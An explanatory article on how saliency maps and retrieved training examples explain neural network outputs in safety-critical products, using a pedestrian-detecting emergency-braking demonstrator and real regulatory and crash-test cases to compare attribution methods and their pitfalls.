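# Showing training examples and salient input features to explain neural network predictions in safety-critical products

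## Two ways to show why a network gave an output

A neural network is a computer program that engineers fit to examples instead of writing as rules. Cars use such networks to recognise pedestrians, and doctors use them to look for tumours in X-ray images. Nobody can find the reason for a network's output by reading the program. AlexNet, an early network for recognising images, has 62 million adjustable numbers (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, 2020), and hardly any of them means anything on its own. Engineers therefore produce displays that explain one output at a time. A saliency map marks the parts of the input that drove the output. Retrieved training examples are earlier cases that support it.

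Such displays matter most where errors hurt people. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, call a system critical if it directly affects human well-being, life or liberty. Safety-critical products are a narrower category, limited to those whose failure can injure or kill someone. They include cars, aircraft and many medical devices.

### A network that reports a pedestrian

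Automatic emergency braking is a convenient example because the task is easy to state. The car must brake if it is about to hit a pedestrian, and must not brake otherwise. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the standard that the US road-safety regulator NHTSA issued in May 2024 requires carmakers to fit systems that detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at up to 45 mph. The task has proved harder than the regulator expected. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from 2029 to 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light.

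Carmakers rarely publish how their systems work, but SMIRK is open to anyone. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents this demonstrator, which brakes a simulated car on a simulated country road. When the radar detects an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network that detects pedestrians. A second network then rejects images that do not resemble the training data, and a set of rules rejects physically absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the overall confidence is above a threshold.

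The *input* of the pedestrian network is the camera image, which is 752 by 480 pixels stored as numbers. The network multiplies and adds these numbers in many successive layers to produce an *output score*, treated here as a number between 0 and 1 that should be high when a pedestrian is in view. SMIRK's network also draws a box around the person. The *parameters* are the adjustable numbers the network uses in this arithmetic.

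A training algorithm sets the parameters using *training examples*, each of which pairs an input with a *label*, the correct answer. Borg and colleagues generated their examples in the simulator. Eight animated figures walked across or along the road in 4,928 scenarios, and the simulator supplied the figure's exact position in every image. The developers trained the network on three of the figures and kept the other five for testing. They also included images without a pedestrian (just under 2%) to discourage false alarms.

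The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a score is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score that the network gives to the correct label. If a pedestrian is present, a score of 0.9 then costs about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Training is a search for the parameters that make the average loss over all training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i), y_i\big)$$

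In this formula, *θ* stands for the parameters, *N* for the number of training examples, *x<sub>i</sub>* and *y<sub>i</sub>* for the image and label of example *i*, *f<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>)* for the network's score, and *ℓ* for the loss. The sum includes every training example, so each can affect the trained network.

The *gradient* makes the search feasible. It is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The training software repeatedly moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. After training, engineers can hold the parameters fixed and compute a different gradient, the slopes of the score with respect to the pixels. Many methods for both kinds of display start from such slopes.

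### What each display shows and leaves out

Suppose the network gives a score of 0.91 to an image of a man stepping onto the road under a high sun. (SMIRK's networks do not explain their outputs, so the displays in this example are invented.) To make a saliency map, software first computes a *feature attribution*, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to this one output. It then draws the scores over the image as a heatmap. *A review of visualisation-as-explanation techniques for convolutional neural networks and their evaluation* (Mohamed, Sirlantzis and Howells, 2022) lists relevance maps, attribution maps, sensitivity maps and activation heatmaps as terms for the same sort of picture. In this example, the map is hottest on the man's legs and on the shadow at his feet.

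Retrieval works on the training set instead. Software gives each training example a score, called a *training data attribution*, for how much it contributed to the same output, and the engineer looks at the images with the highest scores. Here these might be three frames of a man in casual clothes crossing from the left, each with a shadow under him. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025), scores can also be negative, for instance when the network treats a training image as similar to the new one although its label names a different class. A frame with an upright cylinder on the road and no pedestrian could get a negative score for this reason.

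Both displays leave out a good deal. In Bacha and George's zebra example, a saliency map may highlight the stripes without showing whether the network learned stripes from zebras or from something else, and a retrieved training image doesn't show which of its regions mattered. Similarly, the saliency map for the man on the road highlights the shadow but doesn't show where the network learned to respond to shadows. The three retrieved frames contain a man, a shadow, a road and a green field, and any of these could be what mattered. The viewer also has to decide what the highlighted region means. A saliency map is only a mask over the image, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and people turn it into an explanation themselves, usually without noticing.

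Together, the two displays can raise the suspicion that a network is detecting a person's shadow instead of the person. Borg and colleagues restricted SMIRK to clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. In training images of this kind, a person and their shadow would always appear together, and a network could reach a low loss by detecting the shadow. Engineers call a feature a *shortcut* if it predicts the label in the training data but not in the intended use. A car with this shortcut might brake for shadows that no person casts. Truck drivers have complained of false braking that looks similar from the outside. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trade outlet's article from November 2026, reports that they named overpass shadows and guardrails on curves as triggers. Their complaints do not establish which component was at fault, or whether a neural network was involved. In the invented shadow example,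 the developer can test for the shortcut by erasing the shadow from the image, running the network again and checking whether the score falls. Other methods, called *training feature attribution*, combine the two displays by marking the decisive region inside the training image itself.

A missed pedestrian raises the same kind of question, and one real case is still unexplained. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, drove three 2023 car models at 25 mph towards a crossing dummy in the dark. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, under any of the three levels of street lighting. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. The strips help human drivers recognise a moving person.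 The study's author thinks they probably confounded the sensors, but the institute says it is not clear why the two systems performed poorly.

An engineer with access to a camera network in one of these cars could compute both displays for the frames in question. A saliency map might show that the strips lowered the pedestrian score. Retrieval might find training images of reflective barriers or signs from which the network learned to ignore such patterns, or it might find nothing that resembles a person in reflective strips, which would also be informative. But both displays cover only the network. In a design like SMIRK's, the network never receives an image if the radar misses the pedestrian. Even when the network recognises the pedestrian correctly, the check for unfamiliar images, the rules or the threshold can each prevent braking. In these cases the car would hit the dummy, and even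 perfect displays would show no fault in the network.

### Who looks at the displays, and when

McDermid and colleagues distinguish eight groups who may want an explanation, including insurers and courts, and stress that the groups want it at different times. Four users matter most for safety-critical products.

The *developer* looks at the explanations while debugging. She has days rather than seconds, so she can examine hundreds of cases and check a suspicion by changing the data and retraining the network. In SMIRK she would focus on two hazards. One is missing a pedestrian, where the severity is very high but the driver can still brake. The other is ghost braking, i.e. braking for something that is not a pedestrian, which the driver has practically no chance to counteract. A strange display gives her a reason to investigate further and does little harm if it turns out to be wrong.

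The *assessor* has to decide before release whether the evidence for the product is good enough. Borg and colleagues identify the assessor of the safety argumentation as the person who would have to understand SMIRK. McDermid and colleagues show what an assessor might gain from feature attributions, using two networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient is ready to come off mechanical ventilation. The networks were about equally accurate (86.5% and 87.1%), but feature attributions showed that one gave almost no weight to age and gender while the other gave them noticeably more. This does not prove that the first network is fairer, an inference McDermid and colleagues warn against, but a regulator could use it to decide what to ask about.

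The *operator* sees the explanation while using the product, and how much it helps depends on the product. A clinician can study a heatmap before acting on a recommendation, but a driver less than four seconds from a collision cannot, so SMIRK has no driver interface. More generally, McDermid and colleagues doubt that explanations given at the moment of decision would be useful to drivers.

The *investigator* examines a prediction after an accident or a series of complaints. For example, NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023 after 18 complaints of braking without an obstacle, and according to Land Line it was still active in November 2026. An investigator can compute either display for a particular event only if the manufacturer kept the camera image and the exact version of the network. Retrieving training examples also requires the training data.

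The displays don't give any of these users a justification. An attribution describes how the network came to its score but doesn't show whether it was right to train on three figures or to set the threshold where it is. McDermid and colleagues insist that the people who made those choices must answer that question.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

A display can be good in three ways that are often confused. *Faithfulness* is how well it matches what the network actually computes or learned from. *Plausibility* is how convincing it looks to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility does not depend on whether the network was correct or whether the explanation is faithful. *Usefulness* is whether a person does their job better with the display than without it.

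In the braking example, an explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. A map that traces the man's outline looks plausible but may not be faithful. Mohamed and colleagues warn that some of the most appealing methods amount to little more than edge detectors, and an edge detector would trace the man whatever the network had computed. Retrieval has the same weakness, because a training image of a man in an identical coat is persuasive even if the network would have given the same score without ever having seen it. A map that highlights only the shadow looks broken, but it is faithful if the network really does rely on the shadow. In that case, a developer who dismisses the map as noise misses a valuable finding.

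A display can also be useful even if it misrepresents the network's reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical text classifier whose heatmap highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs that come with highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the network's reasoning. Similarly, a braking network's map could highlight the pedestrian when the network is right and the sky when it is wrong. A remote supervisor could work well with this map, but it would always mislead an investigator who took it as an account of what the network computed. A perfectly faithful map can also be useless, for example if it appears on the driver's dashboard half a second before impact.

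Plausibility and faithfulness have diverged in experiments. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, planted known shortcuts in images and then trained networks so that their saliency maps would agree better with the outline of the object. Agreement rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points on average, and maps that matched the outline better did not reliably score higher on tests of faithfulness. The images were small and synthetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to networks used in cars. Even so, developers can train a network to produce reassuring maps without stopping it from relying on the shortcut.

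Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether a display looks right measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness, since anyone who could recognise the network's true reasoning would not need the display. They also consider strict faithfulness unattainable and want researchers to measure degrees of it for particular tasks and kinds of input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines established measures that can rank the same two explanations of the same output in opposite order, so the choice of measure partly determines which explanation is judged more faithful. A manufacturer who calls a saliency map faithful should therefore have to say which measure they used.

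These distinctions matter most to the assessor, who may release a product with a hidden fault if she believes a plausible but untrue display. Anyone who wants to rely on saliency maps or retrieved training examples needs to know whether they accurately show why the network gave its output, whether they help the person who sees them, and which claims they can support in a safety case (the structured argument that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use).

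## How salient input features are computed

A saliency map can score single pixels, square patches or irregular regions. Engineers can compute these scores and turn them into colours in several ways. Two methods can give very different maps of the same image, even if neither map contains an error, because the methods measure different things.

Every method explains a single number, such as the pedestrian score. Let *f*(*x*) be that number for the input *x*. The symbol *x<sub>i</sub>*, which stood for one training example earlier, now stands for one part of the input, such as the brightness of one pixel.

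### What a small change would do

*Sensitivity* is how fast the output would change if one part of the input changed slightly. *Attribution*, in the strict sense, is how much of the output that part accounts for. If a taxi charges €2 per kilometre, the fare's sensitivity to distance is €2 per kilometre on every trip, but distance accounts for €20 of the fare on a 10-kilometre trip. Engineers draw both as heatmaps and call both saliency maps, so a viewer can easily mistake one for the other.

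The simplest method measures sensitivity. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, treated the network as if it were linear close to the image in question:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i w_i x_i + b, \qquad w_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is the slope of the score with respect to pixel *i*. Where the slope is steep, a very small change to the pixel moves the score. A colour image has three slopes per pixel (for red, green and blue), and Simonyan and colleagues drew the largest absolute value of the three. Software computes all the slopes in one *backward pass*, which works from the output back through the layers to the input. A *forward pass* is an ordinary run of the network.

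Simonyan and colleagues used the class score before the softmax, the final step that turns all the class scores into probabilities. A class's probability can also rise because other classes' scores fall, so the slopes of a probability mix evidence about several classes.

The gradient of the output with respect to a feature can be zero even when the feature matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU(*z*) equals *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output would be 0 if *x* were 0. The score of a pedestrian-detection network can also be flat when it is close to 1. Making a pedestrian's coat slightly lighter then doesn't change the score, so the plain gradient can leave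 the pedestrian blank and highlight specks of road instead.

A quick way to try to turn sensitivity into attribution is to multiply each slope by the pixel's value. This method, called gradient times input, works for the taxi, since €2 times 10 is €20, but it usually fails for a network. For example, if *f* = *x*<sub>1</sub> · *x*<sub>2</sub> and the input is (1, 1), both slopes are 1, so each feature gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, but the output is 1.

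### How much of the score each part accounts for

Sundararajan and colleagues solved both problems with *integrated gradients*. The engineer first chooses a *baseline* *x′*, a reference input such as a black image. Software then creates a series of images that fade from the baseline to the real input in equal steps, and computes the gradient at each one. The attribution of a pixel is its average slope along the way, multiplied by how far the pixel moved:

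$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the flat function with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output.

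The attributions always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*), a property called *completeness*. At each small step along the path, the output changes by the sum of each pixel's slope times its change in value, and adding up the steps gives the total change. If the man on the road scores 0.91 and the baseline scores 0.02, the pixels' attributions add up to 0.89. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to get within 5% of the correct total, and they advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is off. This check can reveal numerical errors but not a badly chosen baseline, because completeness holds for every baseline.

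The attributions for the product function depend heavily on the baseline. From the baseline (0, 0), both inputs increase together and each gets ½. From the baseline (1, 0), *x*<sub>1</sub> does not change, so it gets 0 and *x*<sub>2</sub> gets 1. Suppose *x*<sub>1</sub> stands for a visible person, *x*<sub>2</sub> for a visible shadow, and the network reports a pedestrian only if both are present. The person and the shadow get equal credit if the baseline is an empty road, but the shadow gets all of it if the baseline is a person who casts no shadow. Both results are correct, but a developer who sees the second without knowing the baseline would conclude that the network ignores people.

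For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline because it contains no objects and usually gets a score near zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, consider black almost always wrong and prefer a blurred copy of the input or the average image. The formula supports their view, because *x<sub>i</sub>* − *x′<sub>i</sub>* is 0 for a black pixel, which therefore gets no attribution even if the score depends on it. A dark shadow or a man in black clothes would hardly appear on the map, so a black baseline is a poor choice for a braking system.

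A lightly blurred baseline still contains the man. If the network gives it a score of 0.30, the map divides only the remaining 0.61 among the pixels and leaves out what produced the 0.30. Another option, *expected gradients*, averages the result over many baselines from the training data. This removes the dependence on any single image but multiplies the computation required.

The straight path from baseline to input is also a choice. Suppose software starts the product function at (0, 0), raises *x*<sub>1</sub> to 1 first and then raises *x*<sub>2</sub>. The output stays at 0 during the first step and jumps to 1 during the second, so *x*<sub>2</sub> gets everything. In the opposite order *x*<sub>1</sub> gets everything. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, is the average over all possible orders. Here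 it gives ½ to each feature. The general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

*N* is the set of all *d* features, *S* is any group of them without feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are present. The bracket is the change in score when feature *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the probability that the features in *S*, and no others, come before feature *i* in a random order.

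Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same result for the product function, but not for all functions. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is smaller along the whole path and so determines the output. Shapley values give ½ to each, because the output stays at 0 unless both inputs are raised from the baseline. They call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. Better methods can't resolve all such conflicts, because no method can have every property researchers would like.

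Exact Shapley values are rarely practical to compute, because *d* features form 2<sup>*d*</sup> groups. That is more than a million groups for 20 features, and SMIRK's camera image has 360,960 pixels. Engineers therefore combine pixels into regions and estimate the values with software from the *SHAP* family, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. KernelSHAP, the version that works for any network, runs the network on a random sample of groups and fits a linear formula to the scores.

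The engineer also has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent, since a network needs a value for every pixel. Suppose half of all images contain a person with a shadow and the other half contain neither. The network outputs 1 if there is a person and 0 otherwise, and ignores shadows. One rule, the default in KernelSHAP, fills in absent features from a reference image, and correctly gives the shadow an importance of 0. Another rule averages the network's output over all images that match the features present. The average is ½ when no features are specified, but 1 when the shadow is, since a person is always there too. This rule gives the person and the shadow an importance of ¼ each, so the engineer would wrongly conclude that the network uses shadows as a shortcut.

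According to Sarpong and Commey, researchers still disagree about which rule to use. The first rule suits debugging, but it makes the network score images unlike any it was trained on, such as a person without a shadow in bright sun. The second rule avoids such images, but it measures both what a feature predicts and how the network uses it.

### Covering parts of the image

*Occlusion* is the most direct method. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced it for image networks. Software slides a grey square across the image, runs the network at each position and records how far the score drops:

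$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with patch } p \text{ covered})$$

Occlusion covers part of an image with a square and measures how much the network's score falls. If covering a shadow lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.40, the shadow gets an importance of 0.51. Squares of 16 by 16 pixels would cover a SMIRK image in 1,410 positions without overlap, and each position needs a forward pass. Larger squares need fewer passes but locate the feature less precisely.

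Occlusion covers one patch at a time, so it can give misleading scores when features work together. In the product function, setting either input to 0 brings the output to 0, so each feature gets a score of 1 and the scores again add up to 2. Occlusion can also give scores that are too low, which is more dangerous. Suppose a network reports a pedestrian if the image contains a person or a shadow. When both are present, covering either one leaves the output unchanged, so both get a score of 0. A developer who covers the shadow and sees no change therefore can't rule out that the network relies on shadows. She also has to test an image with a shadow but no person. Shapley values would give each feature ½ here, because they include that case.

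*LIME* covers many parts at once. Software divides the image into regions and creates many copies in which it has covered a random selection of them. It runs the network on every copy and then looks for a simple formula *g* that predicts the scores from the list *z* of visible regions:

$$\min_g \ \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here *x<sub>z</sub>* is the covered copy, the weight *π<sub>x</sub>*(*z*) is larger for copies that resemble the original, and the penalty *Ω*(*g*) keeps the formula short. Usually *g* is linear, and the coefficient of each region is its attribution. For the product function there are only four possible copies. If they have equal weight and there is no penalty, LIME gives ½ to each feature and adds a constant of −¼, so the formula predicts ¾ for the original input, where the true output is 1. LIME's attributions describe an approximation,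 and an engineer should check how well it fits before interpreting them. Two runs can also give different attributions because the copies are chosen at random.

KernelSHAP solves the same kind of fitting problem without the penalty, using weights that make the coefficients equal to the Shapley values if it includes every group. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents eight methods, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP, as simple approximations of the network near one input. The methods differ only in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the error of the approximation. When two maps differ, an engineer can start by comparing these choices.

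Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP need only the network's outputs, so an assessor can use them even if a supplier refuses to hand over the parameters. *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks* (Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols, 2021) adds that an engineer can query the network repeatedly to test new hypotheses as they come up. However, when a grey square covers part of a street scene, the score may fall either because the square hid something important or because the network never saw such squares in training. In a product like SMIRK, the engineer also has to query the pedestrian network directly, since the check for unfamiliar images might reject the partly covered images before they can affect the brakes.

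### Working back through the layers

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit in the network divides the relevance it received among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

*R<sub>j</sub>* is the relevance of unit *j*, and *z<sub>ij</sub>* is the value it receives from unit *i*, which is the activity of unit *i* times the weight of the connection. If a unit with relevance 0.8 receives 6 from one unit and −2 from another, it passes 1.2 back to the first and −0.4 to the second. These still add up to 0.8, so the relevance of the pixels adds up to the original score.

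The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the unit had received 6 and −5.9, it would pass back 48 and −47.2. Engineers therefore add a small constant to the denominator or give extra weight to positive contributions. They also often use different rules in different layers. The map depends on these choices as well as on the network.

LRP can also give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues present such a pair, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the criticism. Sarpong and Commey say that LRP's standard rules avoid this problem on certain architectures, which is compatible with the counterexample because the counterexample rules out only a general guarantee. For example, LRP with a single common rule gives the same result as gradient times input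 in a ReLU network without constant terms, and gradients depend only on the function. In other networks, merging layers to make the software run faster in a car could change the LRP map without changing the outputs. Integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values do not have this problem.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) goes back only as far as a late layer. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image. Each filter produces a *feature map*, a coarse grid that records where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives every feature map a weight, adds up the weighted maps and discards negative totals:

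$$L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k a_k A^k\Big), \qquad a_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

*A<sup>k</sup>* is feature map *k*, with *Z* cells, and the weight *a<sub>k</sub>* is the slope of the class score with respect to each cell's value, averaged over the cells. One filter might respond to legs and another to the horizontal edge of a kerb. If stronger activity in the leg filter would raise the pedestrian score and stronger activity in the kerb filter would lower it, the legs appear on the map and the kerb does not.

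The averaging can hide important evidence. If a pattern raises the score in one cell and lowers it by the same amount in another, the two slopes cancel and the whole feature map gets a weight of 0. HiResCAM, a variant, avoids this by multiplying each cell's slope by that cell's activity. Standard Grad-CAM values also don't add up to the score, so a viewer can compare regions within one map but can't say that the legs account for half of the 0.91 score.

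The methods differ widely in how much access to the model and how much computation they need. Most of the computation requirements below come from Sarpong and Commey, and the number of steps for integrated gradients comes from Sundararajan and colleagues.

| Method | What the scores measure | Access needed | Cost of one map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | How fast the output changes with each pixel | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass |
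| Integrated gradients | Each pixel's share of the change from the baseline | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| Shapley values | Average effect of adding a feature, over all orders | Outputs only | One forward pass per sampled group, or 2<sup>*d*</sup> for exact values |
| Occlusion | Drop in the output when one patch is covered | Outputs only | One forward pass per position |
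| LIME | Weight of each region in a simple formula that imitates the network nearby | Outputs only | One forward pass per covered copy |
| LRP | Each pixel's share of the output under the chosen rules | Parameters and activity of every layer | One forward and one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | Support for one class in each cell of a coarse grid | Activity and gradients of one layer | One forward and one backward pass |

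### Detectors, transformers and vision-language models

Most of these methods date from 2013 to 2017, and recent surveys still present them as the main options. For convolutional image networks, Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients, expected gradients, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM among the preferred methods. They also list XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over regions, and RISE, which averages the network's scores over many random masks. Their search ended with papers from 2024, and their table of applications has no row for detectors or vision-language models. Their survey is a guide to the methods researchers consider established, not to the ones carmakers use in 2026.

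A detector like SMIRK's outputs many boxes, each with its own score and coordinates, so the engineer has to choose one number to explain. For a correct detection, she can choose the pedestrian score of the box around the man. If the detector missed him, the final output may have no box around him, and she has to explain why the nearest candidate box that the software discarded scored so low. She could also explain a box's position instead of its score, which would give a different map. Once she has chosen the number, occlusion and RISE work unchanged, and researchers have adapted Grad-CAM to detectors.

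A *vision transformer* cuts the image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. In each layer, *attention weights* determine how much of every other patch goes into the new description of a given patch. They are positive, add up to 1 and cost nothing extra to compute, so it is tempting to draw them as a heatmap. But they are not attributions, for several reasons:

- An attention weight shows how much of a patch the network passes on but not what the patch contains. If patch A has a weight of 0.9 and its content adds nothing to the pedestrian score, it contributes 0. If patch B has a weight of 0.1 and its content is worth 5, it contributes 0.5.
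- Information also travels by other routes. Skip connections copy the description of each patch forward unchanged, and other layers transform it further. Sundararajan and colleagues had already made this point in 2017 about older text networks with attention.
- Attention weights can't be negative, so they can't show that a patch counted against the output. The same weights also serve every class, so a map for "pedestrian" would be identical to a map for "cyclist".
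- Researchers have found very different attention weights that lead to nearly the same predictions, as Sarpong and Commey report.

Some researchers still treat attention as one possible explanation that needs testing. *Attention rollout* improves on the raw weights by following them through all layers. It averages each layer's weights with the skip connection and multiplies the results:

$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(\ell)} + I\big)$$

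*A*<sup>(*ℓ*)</sup> is the table of attention weights in layer *ℓ*, and *I* stands for the skip connection. Rollout accounts for the skip connection, but its formula includes neither the content of the patches nor the output score. An extension of LRP to transformers includes both, because it starts from the score of one class and passes it back through all the layers, including the attention layers. Sarpong and Commey describe rollout and this extension as the two standard methods for transformers. The LRP extension is the better choice for a safety question about one particular output.

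A *vision-language model* generates text from an image and a text input. Suppose one describes the road scene as "a man is stepping onto the road". The model computes a score for each word, so the engineer can compute one map for "man" and another for "stepping". *Grad-CAM* was already used for image captions and questions about images in 2016, and Ivanovs and colleagues list RISE as a method for explaining captions.

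Newer models are harder to explain because they generate long answers, and Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models largely an open problem. The same input can produce different answers, gradients take a lot of compute in very large models, and researchers haven't agreed whether to explain a word, a sentence or the whole answer. Vision-language models that generate text in the same way share these difficulties. With these models, a question such as "Where is the pedestrian?" may also raise the score of the word "pedestrian", and a heatmap over the image doesn't show that influence.

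### Turning the scores into colours

The same attributions can suggest different conclusions depending on how the software draws them. Suppose integrated gradients gives +0.45 to the man's legs, +0.25 to his upper body, +0.40 to the shadow and −0.21 to a barrier behind him. If the software uses different colours for positive and negative scores, the viewer sees that the barrier counted against the label "pedestrian". If it draws absolute values, the barrier looks almost as supportive as the man's upper body. If it draws only positive values, the barrier isn't highlighted at all.

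The same effect appears in Sundararajan and colleagues' network for grading diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Attributions were negative inside each lesion and positive at its edge, which suggested that the network focused on the boundary. A map of absolute values would have highlighted the whole lesion, and a doctor could have concluded that the network used the lesion the way she does.

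The colours have no fixed meaning, so a doctor who moves from one display to another needs a legend. In the retina map, green marks positive scores and red marks negative ones, but the same paper uses red for positive scores in a text example. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a map of a handwritten digit in which red is also positive.

For colour images, the software must also combine each pixel's three channel scores into one. If red gets +0.04, green 0 and blue −0.04, the sum is 0 and the pixel looks irrelevant. Simonyan and colleagues use the largest absolute value in their maps, which would give this pixel 0.04. Sundararajan and colleagues combine the channels and, in some of their pictures, multiply the original image by the result. This keeps the objects recognisable, but a shadow stays dark on the map however high its attribution is.

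The colour scale determines how strong the evidence appears. Software often sets the scale separately for each image, so that the highest-scoring pixel gets the brightest colour. The saliency map of an empty road with a pedestrian score of 0.03 then looks as strong as the map of the man with 0.91. Using the same scale for both images would fix this, but a single extreme pixel can make everything else look blank. Engineers therefore often cap the highest values, which hides how extreme that pixel was.

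Pixel-level maps are usually speckled, and most people find them hard to read. *SmoothGrad* adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients. This requires one backward pass per copy, and the engineer has to choose how much noise to add. More noise gives a smoother picture but describes the network over a wider range of images. The result also depends on whether the gradients keep their signs. If a pixel has a slope of +0.5 in one copy and −0.5 in another, the average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 0.5. Blurring the finished map takes less computation, but it merges the speckles into patches without adding any information from the network. Both methods may make the picture look more convincing than the scores justify.

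Grad-CAM, by contrast, starts with too few values. If the last convolutional layer of a pedestrian-detection network has a grid of 24 by 15 cells, each cell corresponds to about 31 by 32 pixels of a SMIRK image. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the image and fills in the values between the cells, which produces a smooth map. The highest value may lie exactly on the man's shoe, although the cell underneath contains both the shoe and the start of the shadow. Drawing the cells as visible squares would make it clear that the map can't separate the two.

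Sarpong and Commey want every study to state its baseline, the size of its features, and whether its attributions are signed, rescaled, cut off, smoothed or recoloured. The same record would be useful for a product. If an investigator recomputes a map after an accident using a different baseline or colour scale, the same network and camera image may produce a different picture, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that the software had changed.

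## How supporting training examples are found

The network gave the man on the road a score of 0.91, and an engineer wants to see the training examples behind that score. She could retrieve an image that the network represents similarly, or one whose removal from the training set would change the score. Some networks also compare each input with stored examples, and she could look up which of those matched. All of these can be called supporting examples, but they are often different images.

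### Resemblance, influence and prototypes

*Resemblance* is the easiest measure to compute. Just before producing its output, the network reduces the image to a list of perhaps 512 numbers, called an *embedding*. Software can store the embedding of every training image and retrieve those closest to the new image's embedding. For 100,000 training images, this takes one forward pass each and about 0.2 GB of storage. A close match shows that the network treats the two images alike, but not that it learned anything from the training image.

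*Influence* is how much training on an example affects the network's score or loss. To measure it directly, a developer removes the example, trains the network again and records the change. Doing this for each of 100,000 examples means training 100,000 networks, so most methods estimate the change instead.

A *prototype* is an example that the network uses while it computes its output. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced the best-known network of this kind, ProtoPNet. As *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) explains, training forces each prototype to be identical to the network's representation of some patch of a training image, so software can display that patch. For a new image, the network finds the patch closest to the prototype and turns the squared distance *d* into a similarity:

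$$s = \log\frac{d + 1}{d + \epsilon}$$

With a very small constant *ε*, a distance of 0.25 gives a similarity of 1.61 and a distance of 4 gives 0.22. The score of each class is a weighted sum of these similarities. The display needs no extra computation, and the product has to store only the prototypes. However, the developer must build the network this way from the start. On a set of 196 car models, ProtoPNet's accuracy was within 3% of an ordinary network's.

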